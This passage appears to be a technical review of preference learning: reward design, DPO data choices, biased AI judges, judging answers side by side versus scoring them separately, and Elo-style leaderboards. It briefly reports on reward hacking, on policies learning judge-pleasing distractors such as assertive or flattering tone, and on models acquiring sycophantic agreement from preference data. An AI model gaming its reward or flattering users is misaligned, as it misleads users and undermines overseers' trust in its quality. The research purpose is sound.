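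Both rewards rank answers in the judge's order, but their spacing affects the best policy under a KL penalty. If the reference policy also supplied the samples, the first reward gives a policy whose density over quantiles is proportional to $F^{(N-1)/\beta}$. With $N=4$, this is the distribution of the best of 4 samples at $\beta=1$ and the best of 31 at $\beta=0.1$. The second reward favors the top answers much more strongly. With $N=4$ and $\beta \le 3$, the integral of $(F/(1-F))^{3/\beta}$ diverges near $F=1$, so a policy with finitely many answers puts most of its probability on the top few. The judge's mistakes about those few answers then matter a great deal.

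These rewards also depend only on rank within a prompt. Quantiles always run from 0 to 1, so a prompt whose answers have trivial differences gets the same spread of rewards as one whose answers have important differences. This changes how much each prompt counts in training, compared with using the judge's raw scores.

In practice both answers come from the same batch, so they are not independent. A consistent judge also never prefers the worse answer, so the fitted scores grow without limit unless something bounds them. For reward models with bounded scores, Pukdee and colleagues show that the gaps between fitted scores approach those of the independent version as $N$ grows. The mean squared difference between the two versions' gaps shrinks at least as fast as $1/(N-1)$ when the rejected answer is chosen at random, and exponentially when it is the worst in the batch. They leave the case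 of small $N$ open, so the table is exact only for independent rejected answers.

Generating more answers per prompt (a larger $N$) widens the score gap within each pair, which makes the order easier to learn but leaves fewer comparisons between middling answers. In the paper's synthetic test, a large $N$ worked better when there were few pairs, but with 131,072 pairs, $N=2$ beat $N=8$ by up to 10 percentage points. This reversal did not appear on real prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, although 8,192 pairs with $N=2$ matched 2,048 pairs with $N=16$ and required half as many generated answers.

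The sampling policy also matters, because the gap between two answers grows with the share of samples that fall between them. In a test on safety data, adding low-scoring answers to the samples improved the reward model's accuracy, and adding high-scoring ones reduced it. The researchers explain that the important comparisons in safety data are between harmful and acceptable answers, so it is more useful to sample mediocre answers.

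### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the policy on pairs without a separate reward model. It starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty and solves it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Every policy is thus the best policy for some reward, known as its implicit reward. The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for both answers in a pair, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry loss:

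$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)} \log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right).$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, a 1-point lead in implicit reward means that the odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one are $e^{10}$ (about 22,000) times what they were under the reference policy. Only the difference in implicit reward counts, so both answers can become less probable as long as the rejected one's probability falls by a larger factor.

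The loss weights each pair's gradient by $\sigma(\hat r(y^-) - \hat r(y^+))$, where $\hat r$ is the implicit reward, so pairs that the policy ranks wrongly get the most weight. When training begins, the policy equals the reference policy and every pair has a weight of one half. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) points out that a wide gap in the judge's ratings therefore gives a pair no extra weight at the start.

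The log-ratio result carries over. If chosen and rejected answers are independent given the prompt, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_+(y \mid x)}{p_-(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta},$$

as Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) showed in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* With $\beta = 1$ and rejected answers from the reference policy, DPO simply imitates the chosen answers. Smaller values exaggerate the difference between the two distributions. At $\beta = 0.1$, an answer twice as common among chosen answers as among rejected ones gains a factor of $2^{10}$, or 1,024, before normalisation.

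### Better chosen answers or a wider gap

Pan and colleagues argue that DPO's success depends mainly on the quality of the chosen answers. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue that a model can learn from the gap in quality between the two answers in a pair, even when both are weak. Both groups trained the same 8-billion-parameter model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, so the starting model does not explain their different conclusions.

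Pan and colleagues used a reward model to sort answers to each UltraFeedback prompt into five tiers. They measured the results by the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares answers with those of a fixed opponent. When the rejected answer was the worst one, moving the chosen answer from the low tier to the best raised the win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the chosen answer was the best one, moving the rejected answer from the worst tier to the high tier lowered the win rate only from 36.5% to 33.6%.

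Improving the chosen answer also widens the quality gap between it and the rejected one, so the researchers built further datasets to separate the two effects. When the gap stayed roughly constant, better chosen answers added 8.7 points for wide gaps and 7.1 for narrow ones. When the chosen answers were identical, a wider gap added only 1.4 points in one comparison and 0.8 in the other.

Geng and colleagues took chosen answers from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and rejected answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter one. DPO on these pairs raised Tülu's average over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. The original Tülu 3 data, in which GPT-4o judged answers from much larger models, gave an average of 63.0.

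Their clearest demonstration used the number of bold section headings in an answer. A Llama model that normally wrote 5.9 headings wrote 4.4 after fine-tuning on answers with three. After DPO on pairs where the preferred answer had three headings and the other had two, it wrote 81. Reversing the preference reduced the number to 1.1. No training answer had more than three headings, so the model had learned to increase or reduce the number of headings rather than match the number in the preferred answers.

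They then tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. Results improved as the average gap between the two answers widened to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, and then levelled off. Raising the quality of the chosen answers also helped, but only until they were about as good as Tülu's own. Pairing the 72-billion-parameter model with the 32- or 14-billion-parameter one made Tülu worse. The probabilities of both answers fell in those runs, and the researchers suspect that DPO was suppressing good behaviour because even the rejected answers were much better than Tülu's.

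These findings conflict only in part. Both groups find that a gap between the two answers is useful up to a point, and that very weak chosen answers limit the gains. But Geng and colleagues find little benefit from chosen answers that are better than the trained model's own, while the other study finds a large effect of quality. Some of the low-tier answers in that study may have been worse than the trained model's own, which would explain part of the effect. The choice of benchmark may explain more of it. The improvement in chosen answers that added 10.7 points on AlpacaEval added only 1.1 on school maths and 0.9 on instruction following. AlpacaEval is scored by a judge model, which may favour the same qualities as the reward model that sorted the answers.

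Training on pairs of good answers does little if the two answers are equally good. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026), a Llama model trained on 2,000 pairs with tied scores reached a length-adjusted win rate of 2.7% when both answers were good and 2.9% when both were bad. For a Mistral model, the figures were 4.2% and 3.3%.

Raising the minimum gap also leaves fewer pairs. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* varied the minimum from one rating point to five, which cut the pairs from 148,764 to 1,815, but the win rate stayed between 36.6% and 39.0%. A gap can also be too wide. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) compared 21 ways of choosing pairs by reward and recommends a rejected answer two standard deviations below the prompt's mean. If rewards are normally distributed, the worst of about 30 samples is that low on average, so the worst of a larger batch is, on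 average, lower than recommended.

On reasoning tasks, training on pairs can improve a model even when the preferred answer is incorrect. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a model on four kinds of pairs of maths solutions, including pairs in which an incorrect solution was labelled as better than a correct one. All four raised its maths score, from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%. They conclude that much of the training signal comes from the quality of the reasoning rather than the final answer. Some of the gain might also come from DPO training regardless of the labels. However, when Geng and colleagues reversed the labels in a test with general prompts, the average score fell below its starting point.

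### Shortcuts from a fixed pair of models

If one model writes every chosen answer and another writes every rejected one, any habit that distinguishes the models predicts the label. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) shows that guessing the label from one such habit succeeds with probability $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12|p_c - p_r|$, where $p_c$ and $p_r$ are the rates at which the habit appears in chosen and rejected answers. In the bullet-point example above, this probability is 80%, and collecting more pairs does not reduce it.

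They found strong shortcuts of this kind. The chosen answer was longer in 82% of pairs from two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 0.6 billion parameters, compared with 55% in a dataset that used many generators and an AI judge. OLMo 2 pairs had almost no length bias, but formatting features such as bold text still distinguished the chosen answers from the rejected ones in maths problems.

DPO on the judged dataset raised a small OLMo model's average score by 4.8 points, while data from single pairs of models lowered it by 0.14 points on average. Using nine generators without a judge gave better results than single pairs for three of the four trained models, but did not match the judged data. These results are less favourable to strong-against-weak pairs than the Tülu result. This study also used different prompts and generators, and mostly trained smaller models, so it is unclear how often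 strong-against-weak pairs work.

Pairs can transmit more than formatting. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a model can acquire a tendency to agree with users from neutral data. The paper's tests included pairs of larger and smaller Qwen3 models.

### Selecting pairs for a biased judge

To use fewer labels, some developers ask the judge to compare only the pairs they expect to be most informative. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this changes which of the judge's errors affect the reward.

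Suppose one answer in every pair is longer than the other by the same amount. An AI judge picks the longer answer 10 percentage points more often than people do on factual questions, and 10 points less often on creative tasks. If half the pairs are of each kind, the errors cancel and the reward model learns no overall length bias. If the selection rule takes 80% of its pairs from factual questions, the average error is $0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 10 = 6$ points in favour of longer answers.

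In general, let $\delta(z)$ be the judge's probability of preferring the first answer in comparison $z$ minus people's probability, and let $X(z)$ be the difference between the two answers' features. The error that reaches the reward model is

$$b = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \nu}\big[\omega(z)\,\delta(z)\,X(z)\big],$$

where $\nu$ is the ordinary distribution of comparisons and $\omega(z)$ is how many times more often the selection rule includes $z$. The average can be zero when $\omega$ is 1 everywhere and far from zero after selection. Checking the judge on ordinary pairs would not reveal the problem, and collecting more verdicts under the same rule would not remove it.

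The proposed remedy uses the judge's verdicts and some human labels to jointly estimate people's preferences and the judge's deviations from them. It selects pairs that are still informative about people's preferences after accounting for those deviations, and it prioritizes errors that would change the final policy.

They tested their method with 17 AI judges on archived votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two models. They measured regret, the estimated loss from using the learned reward instead of one fitted to separate human votes. Average regret, in thousandths, was 1.99 for their method, 2.81 for a similar method that ignored the judge's deviations when selecting pairs, and 4.88 for random selection. Choosing pairs by the uncertainty of their outcome gave 13.42, worse than the 8.86 from collecting no new labels.

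The improvement in predicting human votes was tiny (58.27% correct, against 58.22% for random selection), and the researchers did not train a language model on the resulting rewards. The method also needs enough past data to learn how the judge deviates. In a simulation, it did worse than the simpler method when past comparisons were scarce, and better once there were twice as many of them as new verdicts.

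## How judging answers side by side changes the verdict

A developer can compare answers in two ways. In absolute (or pointwise) judging, the judge scores each answer alone, and the developer then subtracts, ranks or pairs the scores. In pairwise judging, the judge sees both answers together and chooses one, so each answer can change how the judge sees the other. The Borda theorem and the best-of-N formulas omit this effect because they take the judge's preferences as given and describe how training turns them into rewards.

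### Why a rival can change the judgement

People often compare two things on the features that differ most between them and neglect the rest. Bower and Balzano (2020), in *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features*, build this habit into the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(y \succ z) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{k \in \tau(y,z)} w_k\,\big(u_k(y) - u_k(z)\big)\Big).$$

Here $u_k(y)$ is the value of feature $k$ in answer $y$, $w_k$ is the feature's importance, and $\tau(y,z)$ is the set of features that stand out in the pair $(y,z)$. If every feature stood out in every pair, this would be an ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

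Suppose accuracy has a weight of 3 and a confident tone has a weight of 0.5. Answer A scores 0.8 for accuracy and 0.2 for tone, and answer B scores 0.6 and 0.9. A's weighted total is 2.5, and B's is 2.25. But the answers differ most in tone, and a judge who considers only tone puts B ahead by 0.35 points and picks it 59% of the time.

Bower and Balzano give a real example in which people judged which of two US legislative districts was more compact. They chose district A over B every time, B over C 67% of the time, and A over C 70% of the time. If each district had one fixed score, people would have chosen A over C at least as often as they chose A over B.

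### Assertive, wordy and flattering answers

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, looked for a similar weakness in language models that act as judges. They use the term "distracted evaluation" for cases where a judge has a clear criterion but changes its verdict because of a feature irrelevant to that criterion. They tested assertive tone, wordiness and flattery as distractors. They instructed other models to rewrite answers to add each distractor without changing the facts or correcting any mistakes.

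The judges were two Llama and two Qwen models, with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. In the pairwise format they could choose either answer or declare a tie, and the researchers combined the results from both orders of presentation. In the absolute format they scored one answer at a time from 1 to 7.

One dataset was MT-Bench, a public set of 80 questions with answers from six models. Each judge first chose between two original answers. The researchers then added a distractor to the losing answer and asked the judge again. The verdict flipped about 35% of the time with pairwise judging and 9% with absolute scores. The three distractors had almost equal effects, and the large judges were about as susceptible as the small ones. MT-Bench has no answer key, so a flip shows that style changed the verdict but not that the new verdict was wrong.

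The other dataset, IFEval-TweakSet, does have an answer key. Each of its 400 prompts combines a question with three formatting rules that a program can check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. When both answers followed all the rules and only one contained a distractor, the correct verdict was a tie. Judges declared a tie in 2–7% of pairwise comparisons, but gave the two answers equal scores in 85–93% of cases when they scored each answer separately.

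The researchers also paired plain answers that followed every rule with assertive ones that broke some. When the assertive answer broke one or two rules, the two large judges' pairwise accuracy fell sharply, but their absolute scores stayed about as accurate as before.

Part of the advantage of absolute scores comes from their coarseness. On a seven-point scale, two answers can get the same score because the judge ignored the distractor, or because its preference was too slight to change the score by a whole point. Such a scale would also hide small differences in quality. The rule-breaking test shows that the scores could still reflect a clear fault, but it doesn't show whether they reflect subtler ones.

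### What a policy would learn from such labels

Training on verdicts swayed by a distractor would push a policy towards that distractor, because a change of tone is usually easier to learn than a better answer. Suppose a judge picks the more assertive of two equally good answers 70% of the time. A Bradley–Terry fit then gives the assertive answer a reward $\log(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$ higher than the other. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy multiplies the odds of the assertive version over the plain one by about 4,800.

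Suppose instead that the judge scores the answers separately, gives both the same score in 90% of pairs and scores the assertive version higher in the rest. If ties count as half a win, the assertive version wins 55% of the time and its odds rise by a factor of about 7. A developer who discards the tied pairs loses this protection, because the assertive version wins every remaining pair.

These figures are hypothetical. Tripathi and colleagues tested judges and did not train a policy on the verdicts. When they rewrote the answers of the three lowest-ranked models in an assertive tone, those models climbed steeply in a ranking based on pairwise verdicts but moved less in one based on absolute scores.

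The few results from trained policies instead favor judging answers side by side, but they don't isolate the effect of the format. In *Think-RM* (2025), policies trained on pairwise verdicts did better on AlpacaEval 2 than policies trained on separate scores, and their answers were about 5% longer. But the pairwise judge was also a different kind of reward model, which reasons in text before deciding, and AlpacaEval 2 itself compares answers side by side. *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025) reports that a pairwise reward model let the policy drift far from its starting point without reward hacking (raising the reward without improving the answers).

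### Forced choices and missing ties

Judges may pick winners even when they score the answers almost equally. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini compare two strong answers to each of 29 tasks, repeating each comparison 50 times, and also score each answer alone 50 times. The mean scores of the two answers differed by an average of 0.19 points out of 10 for one judge and 0.36 for the other, yet both judges kept choosing winners. On average, 13.6% of repeated verdicts differed from the judge's own majority verdict.

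Yagubyan concludes that a forced choice amplifies differences that do not exist, since neither judge's scores differed significantly between the two sets of answers. But that test pooled all 29 tasks, so gaps in opposite directions could cancel. Repeated scores typically had a spread of 0.6 points, so the difference between two averages of 50 scores each has a standard error of about 0.12. A gap of 0.36 is three times that, so on some tasks the judge may have had a real preference that was too slight to show in any single score.

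The verdicts were also steadier than the average suggests. On the median task, only 4–6% of repeats differed from the majority, though for each judge the rate exceeded 20% on eight of the 29 tasks. Random flips mostly add noise to training, and repeated votes can average them out. Repeated votes do not remove a steady preference for one style, which changes which answers rank highest.

Stronger judges have not removed the problem. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, paired answers with the same content, but added source labels and other marks of citation to one of them. On questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several documents, GPT-5.5 chose the answer with citations 86% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it 51% of the time and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47%, and many of their other verdicts were ties.

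Telling judges to ignore citations and declare ties more readily removed this preference, but it also made them miss real differences between answers. The researchers built 100 pairs in which both answers were correct but the one with citations omitted or weakened a step in its reasoning. Two human annotators both preferred the complete answer in 91 pairs. Under the strictest instructions, GPT-5.5 chose the complete answer only 2% of the time and the other two judges 11–15%, and nearly all the remaining verdicts were ties. Under a milder instruction to put correctness first, Claude's rate still fell to 71.5% and DeepSeek's to 79%.

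The remedy that worked was to have a model rewrite each answer as a plain record of its content before the judge compared the records. The three judges then chose the complete answer in 97–100% of cases, but the method cost more than five times as much. The record notes missing support, so writing it already involves some judging.

### The case for direct comparison

When rewards come from comparing answers to the same prompt, the judge must be able to tell those answers apart. Predicting which prompts tend to get good answers doesn't help, because it shifts all of a prompt's rewards equally. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) found that absolute scores can fail in this way. GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with reference scores across 5,000 prompts, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. The judge used only about 20 different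 values on a scale from 0 to 100.

On 7,000 pairs of answers, GPT-5 gave both answers the same score 59.8% of the time but declared a tie in only 3.9% of direct comparisons. Choosing by score captured 21.1% of the improvement that a perfect choice would have made over a random one, while direct comparison captured 61.2%. When the scores tied but the reference preferred one answer, direct comparison agreed with the reference 78.5% of the time, so many of the choices GPT-5 made in place of ties were correct. But full pairwise judging did worse than scoring when GPT-5 had to pick the best of four answers under strict cost accounting. Results also depended heavily on the judge. In another test, absolute scores captured 18.6% of the possible improvement with Llama 3.3 70B and 69.4% with GPT-5.2.

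Human experts also tend to agree more when they compare. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings, both by comparing them and by rating them from one to five. Agreement between the experts' rankings, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. One reason is that a strict marker and a generous one can rate the same painting differently but still agree on which of two paintings is better. But comparisons do not show whether the better painting is any good, so the researchers set the scale for quality using ratings that the experts agreed on.

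Judges could also agree because they share a shortcut. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 51 lawyers and legal documents that Claude Opus 4.6 had written at three intended levels of quality. The lawyers picked the document meant to be better in 66.9% of comparisons, while scores from a detailed rubric ordered the pair correctly 54.2% of the time. Comparisons took a median of 1.9 minutes, against 4.7 for rubric scoring. Eight AI judges were also more accurate when comparing documents than when scoring them with the rubric.

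Better documents were usually longer, so the researchers regenerated the weaker ones to reverse which was longer and brought lawyers back for 300 more comparisons. They estimate that about 66% of the lawyers' success above chance was associated with length. Removing that share would lower the lawyers' success rate from 66.9% to about 56%, close to the rubric's figure. This adjustment may understate how well comparison works, since a thorough legal analysis often has to be longer and length may have helped the rubric scores too.

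Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) found in *The Comparative Trap* that whether it is better to judge answers side by side or separately depends on the answers. They tested both formats on ordinary pairs from MT-Bench and adversarial pairs from LLMBar, in which the worse answer looks polished but fails to follow the instruction. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched human labels.

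| Judge | Ordinary, scored separately | Ordinary, compared | Adversarial, scored separately | Adversarial, compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51.6 | 60.7 | 52.4 | 36.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 61.7 | 67.2 | 78.1 | 68.0 |
| GPT-4 | 54.6 | 67.9 | 82.8 | 77.7 |
| GPT-4o | 52.3 | 69.4 | 87.8 | 85.9 |

Judging answers side by side worked better than scoring them separately in every row of the results for ordinary pairs, and worse in every row for adversarial pairs, though the gap on adversarial pairs was smaller with better judges. The reversal may be exaggerated because the scoring methods differed slightly. On LLMBar, the researchers averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each, which makes ties rare. On MT-Bench, they used the single score the judge produced.

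The researchers read the judges' explanations for 100 wrong pairwise verdicts, and 64 of them accurately described the weaknesses of the worse answer, even though the judge had chosen it. Analysing each answer alone before comparing them raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy on adversarial pairs from 68.0% to 78.1%, but lowered it on ordinary pairs from 67.2% to 64.1%.

### Three or more answers at once

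A judge that chooses from a longer list, or ranks it, has more rivals to be influenced by. Tripathi and colleagues showed Llama 3 judges three answers, replaced one of them and checked whether the order of the other two reversed. It did in 7–11% of cases when the replaced answer came last in the list, and in 14–17% when it came first. (Judges can also be intransitive, preferring A to B and B to C but not A to C.)

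Similar options take support from each other. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) tested a commercial model that sorts customers' messages into categories. Adding an option changed the model's top choice in 5–6% of cases, or 15% if the new option paraphrased an existing one. An option that resembled a wrong category drew support away from it, which improved the odds of the right one. If judges of answers behave the same way, near-duplicates hurt the answer they copy when the judge picks one favourite from a list. But under the Borda rule, which gives an answer a point for each answer ranked below it, near-duplicates help the answers that beat them.

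An answer's position affects the verdict more as lists grow. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), models picked options near the top more often as the list got longer, wherever the correct one was. Shuffling the list for each verdict stops this bias from favouring particular answers, but the verdicts still carry less information about quality.

### Choosing a format for rewards

Absolute scores are the safer source of reward when the criterion is clear and the policy could easily learn to imitate quality, as with instruction-following or factual accuracy. They are also safer when many equally good answers should earn the same reward. The scale has to be fine enough to register differences that matter. *TrustJudge* (2025) recommends a 100-point scale and averaging over the judge's probabilities for each score, but a longer scale is not enough by itself, since GPT-5 tends to use only 20 values.

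Direct comparison is safer when the answers are alike in length and style but differ in ways that are hard to put into a rubric, such as how persuasive a legal argument is. The judge should see the answers in both orders and be allowed to call a tie, and the developer should keep the ties as evidence that neither answer should be reinforced over the other.

A third option is to train the reward model on comparisons but have it score each answer separately when rewarding the policy. *Think Before You Score* (2026) does this for image generation, partly because comparing each image with only a few others would make its reward depend on which others were chosen. Separate scoring removes that dependence, but if a distractor swayed the comparisons used to train the reward model, the model will still reward that distractor. Developers can check for this before training by adding distractors to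 answers of known quality. They can also use pairs with small, known differences to check that the judge still detects the differences that matter.

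## Elo-style ratings and the pool of opponents

An Elo system combines a judge's verdicts on many pairs of answers into one rating per contestant. The rating rises after a win and falls after a loss, by an amount that depends on the opponent's rating. Arpad Elo developed the system for chess. AI researchers use it and related systems to rank models, and sometimes to reward answers during training. The ratings adjust for the strength of opponents, but if one number per contestant can't predict every result, the adjustment is wrong and a contestant's rating depends on who played whom.

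### The update rule

If A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, A's expected score in a match is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}.$$

After the match, A's rating becomes

$$R_A + K\,(S_A - E_A),$$

where $S_A$ is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. B loses whatever A gains. The constant $K$ is the most that one match can move a rating.

With $K = 32$, a player who beats an equally rated opponent gains 32 × (1 − 0.5) = 16 points. A player rated 400 points above an opponent has an expected score of 10/11, or 0.91, so they gain about 3 points for a win and lose 29 for a loss. Ten wins and one loss roughly cancel out. A strong player therefore cannot raise their rating by beating weak opponents, as long as the formula predicts those results correctly.

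The expected score is the Bradley–Terry formula in different units, where 1 Bradley–Terry point equals $400/\ln 10$, or about 174, Elo points. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, show that each update is a step of gradient descent on the Bradley–Terry loss for the latest match. Elo therefore estimates Bradley–Terry scores one match at a time. The usual values of $K$, from 10 to 40, correspond to step sizes of about 0.06 to 0.23 on the Bradley–Terry scale.

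With a fixed $K$ the ratings never stop moving, but they tend towards a balance point. Let $Q_{ij}$ be the share of matches between players $i$ and $j$, and $P_{ij}$ the true probability that $i$ wins. At the balance point, every player $i$ satisfies

$$\sum_j Q_{ij}\,\big(P_{ij} - E_{ij}\big) = 0,$$

so each player wins as often as the ratings predict. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity*, prove that exactly one set of ratings does this, up to an additive constant, if the matches link all the players. The match-ups $Q$ don't matter if the results follow the Bradley–Terry formula. If they do not, Hamilton and colleagues prove that some change in the match-ups will change the final ratings.

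### A cycle of three models

A player who wins 75% of matches against a single opponent settles $400 \log_{10} 3$, or about 191 points, above that opponent. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 75% of the time. Their ratings then depend on which matches take place.

| Matches played | A's rating minus B's | A's rating minus C's |
|---|---|---|
| A–B and A–C | +191 | −191 |
| A–B and B–C | +191 | +382 |
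| A–C and B–C | −382 | −191 |
| All three pairs equally often | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, A never meets C. A would lose 75% of its matches against C, but the ratings predict that it would win 90% of them.

Ratings can also be badly wrong without a cycle. Tang and colleagues construct five players with a clear order of strength, in which player 2 beats player 3 60% of the time and does at least as well as player 3 against everyone else. Player 3 meets only the weakest player, beats it 99% of the time, and ends with a Bradley–Terry score of 4.60. Player 2 would beat the same opponent just as often but never meets it, and ends with 0.89, about 644 Elo points behind player 3. More data of the same kind would not help, since the confidence intervals for the two scores were already narrow and far apart with 10,000 simulated matches.

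The same researchers show that if opponents are drawn independently from one pool, the final ratings rank players by their average win rate. This is the Borda theorem applied to models instead of answers.

### Match order, copies and prompts

Elo gives more weight to recent matches. Suppose A and B start with equal ratings, and A wins ten matches in a row and then loses ten. With $K = 32$, A finishes about 130 points behind B. If the losses come first, A finishes about 130 points ahead. A Bradley–Terry fit to all 20 matches at once gives them equal ratings.

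Tang and colleagues tested whether match order affects Elo ratings by shuffling a year of online chess games 100 times and recalculating the ratings each time. The ratings from the original order were a clear outlier. Sensitivity to order may be desirable for chess players, because they improve and their recent form matters. But a model with fixed parameters doesn't change between matches, so its recent results deserve no extra weight.

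Near-identical entrants matter for the same reason as near-duplicate answers. If the three models in the cycle all play each other equally often, they have equal ratings. Suppose an exact copy of C joins, scoring evenly against C and matching C's results against the others. B gains an opponent it usually beats, and A gains one it usually loses to. In a new round robin, B's rating settles about 88 points above A's, even though A still beats B three times out of four. If the results fitted the Bradley–Terry formula, adding the copy would not change the rating gaps.

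Changing the mix of prompts can reverse a ranking even when there are only two models. Suppose A beats B on 70% of coding prompts but only 40% of writing prompts. If half the prompts are about coding, A wins 55% of matches and its rating settles 35 points above B's. If only a fifth are, A wins 46% and its rating settles 28 points below B's.

### Evidence from Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena's leaderboard first used Elo and later switched to a Bradley–Terry fit. The switch removed the ratings' dependence on match order but not on the pool of opponents.

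Tang and colleagues tested whether about 1.5 million Arena votes on 129 models fitted the Bradley–Terry formula, and rejected it (p = 0.001), but the departure was small. Elo's average prediction loss was 0.661, compared with 0.693 for random guessing, and a system that tracked every pair of models separately did no better, at 0.662. One number per model therefore summarises this leaderboard well on average. Average accuracy is weaker evidence about the order of two neighbouring models, which may depend on a few percentage points.

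Strong models also tended to meet other strong models, with a correlation of 0.37 between the ratings of the two models in a match. Fang and colleagues note that standard theory assumes the choice of match-ups is independent of strength.

The most detailed criticism of the leaderboard concerns which models enter the pool. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions shortly before releasing Llama 4. To measure the benefit, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models ranked between them.

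The first gap is well within the margin of error, which was about 20 points for each copy, and selection helps because it favors scores that are too high by chance. If each score has a standard error of 10 points, the higher score of two identical entries is on average 5.6 points too high, and the highest of 27 is about 20 points too high. When the versions really differ, part of the gain is real, because the company finds out which one Arena users prefer. Singh and colleagues found larger gains in simulations where the versions varied in strength, but they report the size inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions and about 50 from 20.

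Sampling was also unequal, with the most heavily sampled models from Google and OpenAI appearing in up to 34% of a day's matches and models from Reka, a smaller company, in at most 3.3%. The organisers had also withdrawn 205 of 243 public models without announcing it, mostly by cutting their sampling rate to almost zero, while officially listing only 47 as retired. If the Bradley–Terry formula held, unequal sampling alone would affect only the precision of the ratings. Withdrawals cause a larger problem when the prompts change over time, because an older model's rating then reflects prompts that newer models were never tested on.

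A company whose models appear in more matches also gets more of the Arena's prompts to train on. In a controlled test, Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning mixture from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test set built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the benefit on other tasks was limited. Here the pool affected what a model learned as well as how it ranked. The researchers disclose that most of them worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

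When two models have nearly equal ratings, a few votes can decide their order. For a model with 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, deleting one loss raises its rating by about 0.12 points if the opponents' ratings stay fixed. Deleting nine losses, or 0.3% of its votes, would move it past a model that was 1 point ahead. But the rating's standard error is about 6 points, so a 1-point lead is weak evidence that one model is better than the other.

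To study the mix of prompts, Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, sorted the prompts in an Arena dataset into 30 clusters and fitted Bradley–Terry scores for 52 models in each. They then used five models' scores to build an artificial population of users and tasks in which they knew each model's average usefulness.

One vote per user and task was enough to recover the correct order when the clusters were in their actual proportions. The researchers also searched for a harder mix, changing each cluster's weight by at most a factor of five while keeping every model's average usefulness the same. Under this mix, ranking by single votes gave the wrong order however many users voted. Simple averaging needed 96 repeated votes per user and task to recover the right order, while better estimators needed four. Single votes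 failed only when the mix was at least 90% of the way from the actual proportions to the hardest case, so the actual leaderboard may be fairly safe. The researchers do not report how the real ranking would change.

Repeated votes help because a single vote records who won but not by how much. Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of repeats needed grows slowly, with the logarithm of 1 over the smallest gap in average usefulness. But even a few repeats would be a change for the Arena, where users in an early dataset cast fewer than three votes each on average (240,000 votes from 90,000 users).

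### Tournaments as training rewards

A training reward can come from the same kind of contest. According to *Tournament of Prompts* (2025), *Reward Reasoning Models* used Elo ratings and knockout tournaments to reward a language model in reinforcement learning. Other systems used Elo to turn people's rankings of behaviour into numerical rewards, or to decide which prompts or reward functions to keep and modify. When answers are sampled for one training step, each is compared only a few times, too few for its Elo rating to settle. Two methods from 2026 instead base rewards directly on the answers' tournament results.

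In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) sample a group of answers to each prompt, rank them in a tournament, and give the answer ranked $k$ of $N$ a reward of $1 - (k-1)/(N-1)$. They then compute advantages as in GRPO. They compared five tournament formats by training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to plan trips, with eight answers per group. The win rates below are against plans from strong commercial models.

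| Format | Comparisons per group | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | – | 16.4% |
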